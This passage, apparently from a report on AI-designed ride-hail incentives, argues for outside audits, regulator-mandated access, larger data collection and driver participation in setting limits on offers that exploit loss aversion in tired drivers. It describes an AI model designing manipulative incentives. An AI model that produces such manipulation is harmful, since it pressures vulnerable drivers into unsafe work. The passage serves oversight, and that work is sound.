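The company could run all of these checks and publish only the flattering results. An outside reviewer would need the system's objective, the options it rejected, the rules that set the targets and the offers drivers received. Carroll and colleagues observe that researchers usually need the owner's permission to study a system in use, and owners rarely give it because the findings could damage their reputation. A regulator may therefore have to require access.

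Outside testing of the underlying model isn't a substitute for these checks. Google includes independent external testing in its assessment of harmful manipulation by Gemini 4 Argon, but a ride-hail company adds its own objective, budget and driver data. Akbulut and colleagues tested a model that talked to people. They did not assess the risk of someone using the model to produce manipulative material for others, which is closer to what happens in D.

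The company would also have to collect better data. It would need about 1,500 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 35 to 40 percent in the share who take another trip. To detect the same rise among the most vulnerable 2 percent, it would need almost 150,000 drivers in total. Binns and colleagues had records from 258 drivers, so volunteers' data could hardly reveal such a rise. A large platform could detect it, but besides trips it would have to record drivers' earnings after expenses, hours without rest, accidents and later opinions, including those of drivers who have quit.

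Even with all this data, somebody would still have to decide how many extra trips should be allowed to depend on loss aversion, and after how many hours the company must stop sending offers to a tired driver. The model that designs the incentives can estimate what each limit would cost the company and the drivers. The people who set the limits should include drivers and people who don't profit from the extra trips.
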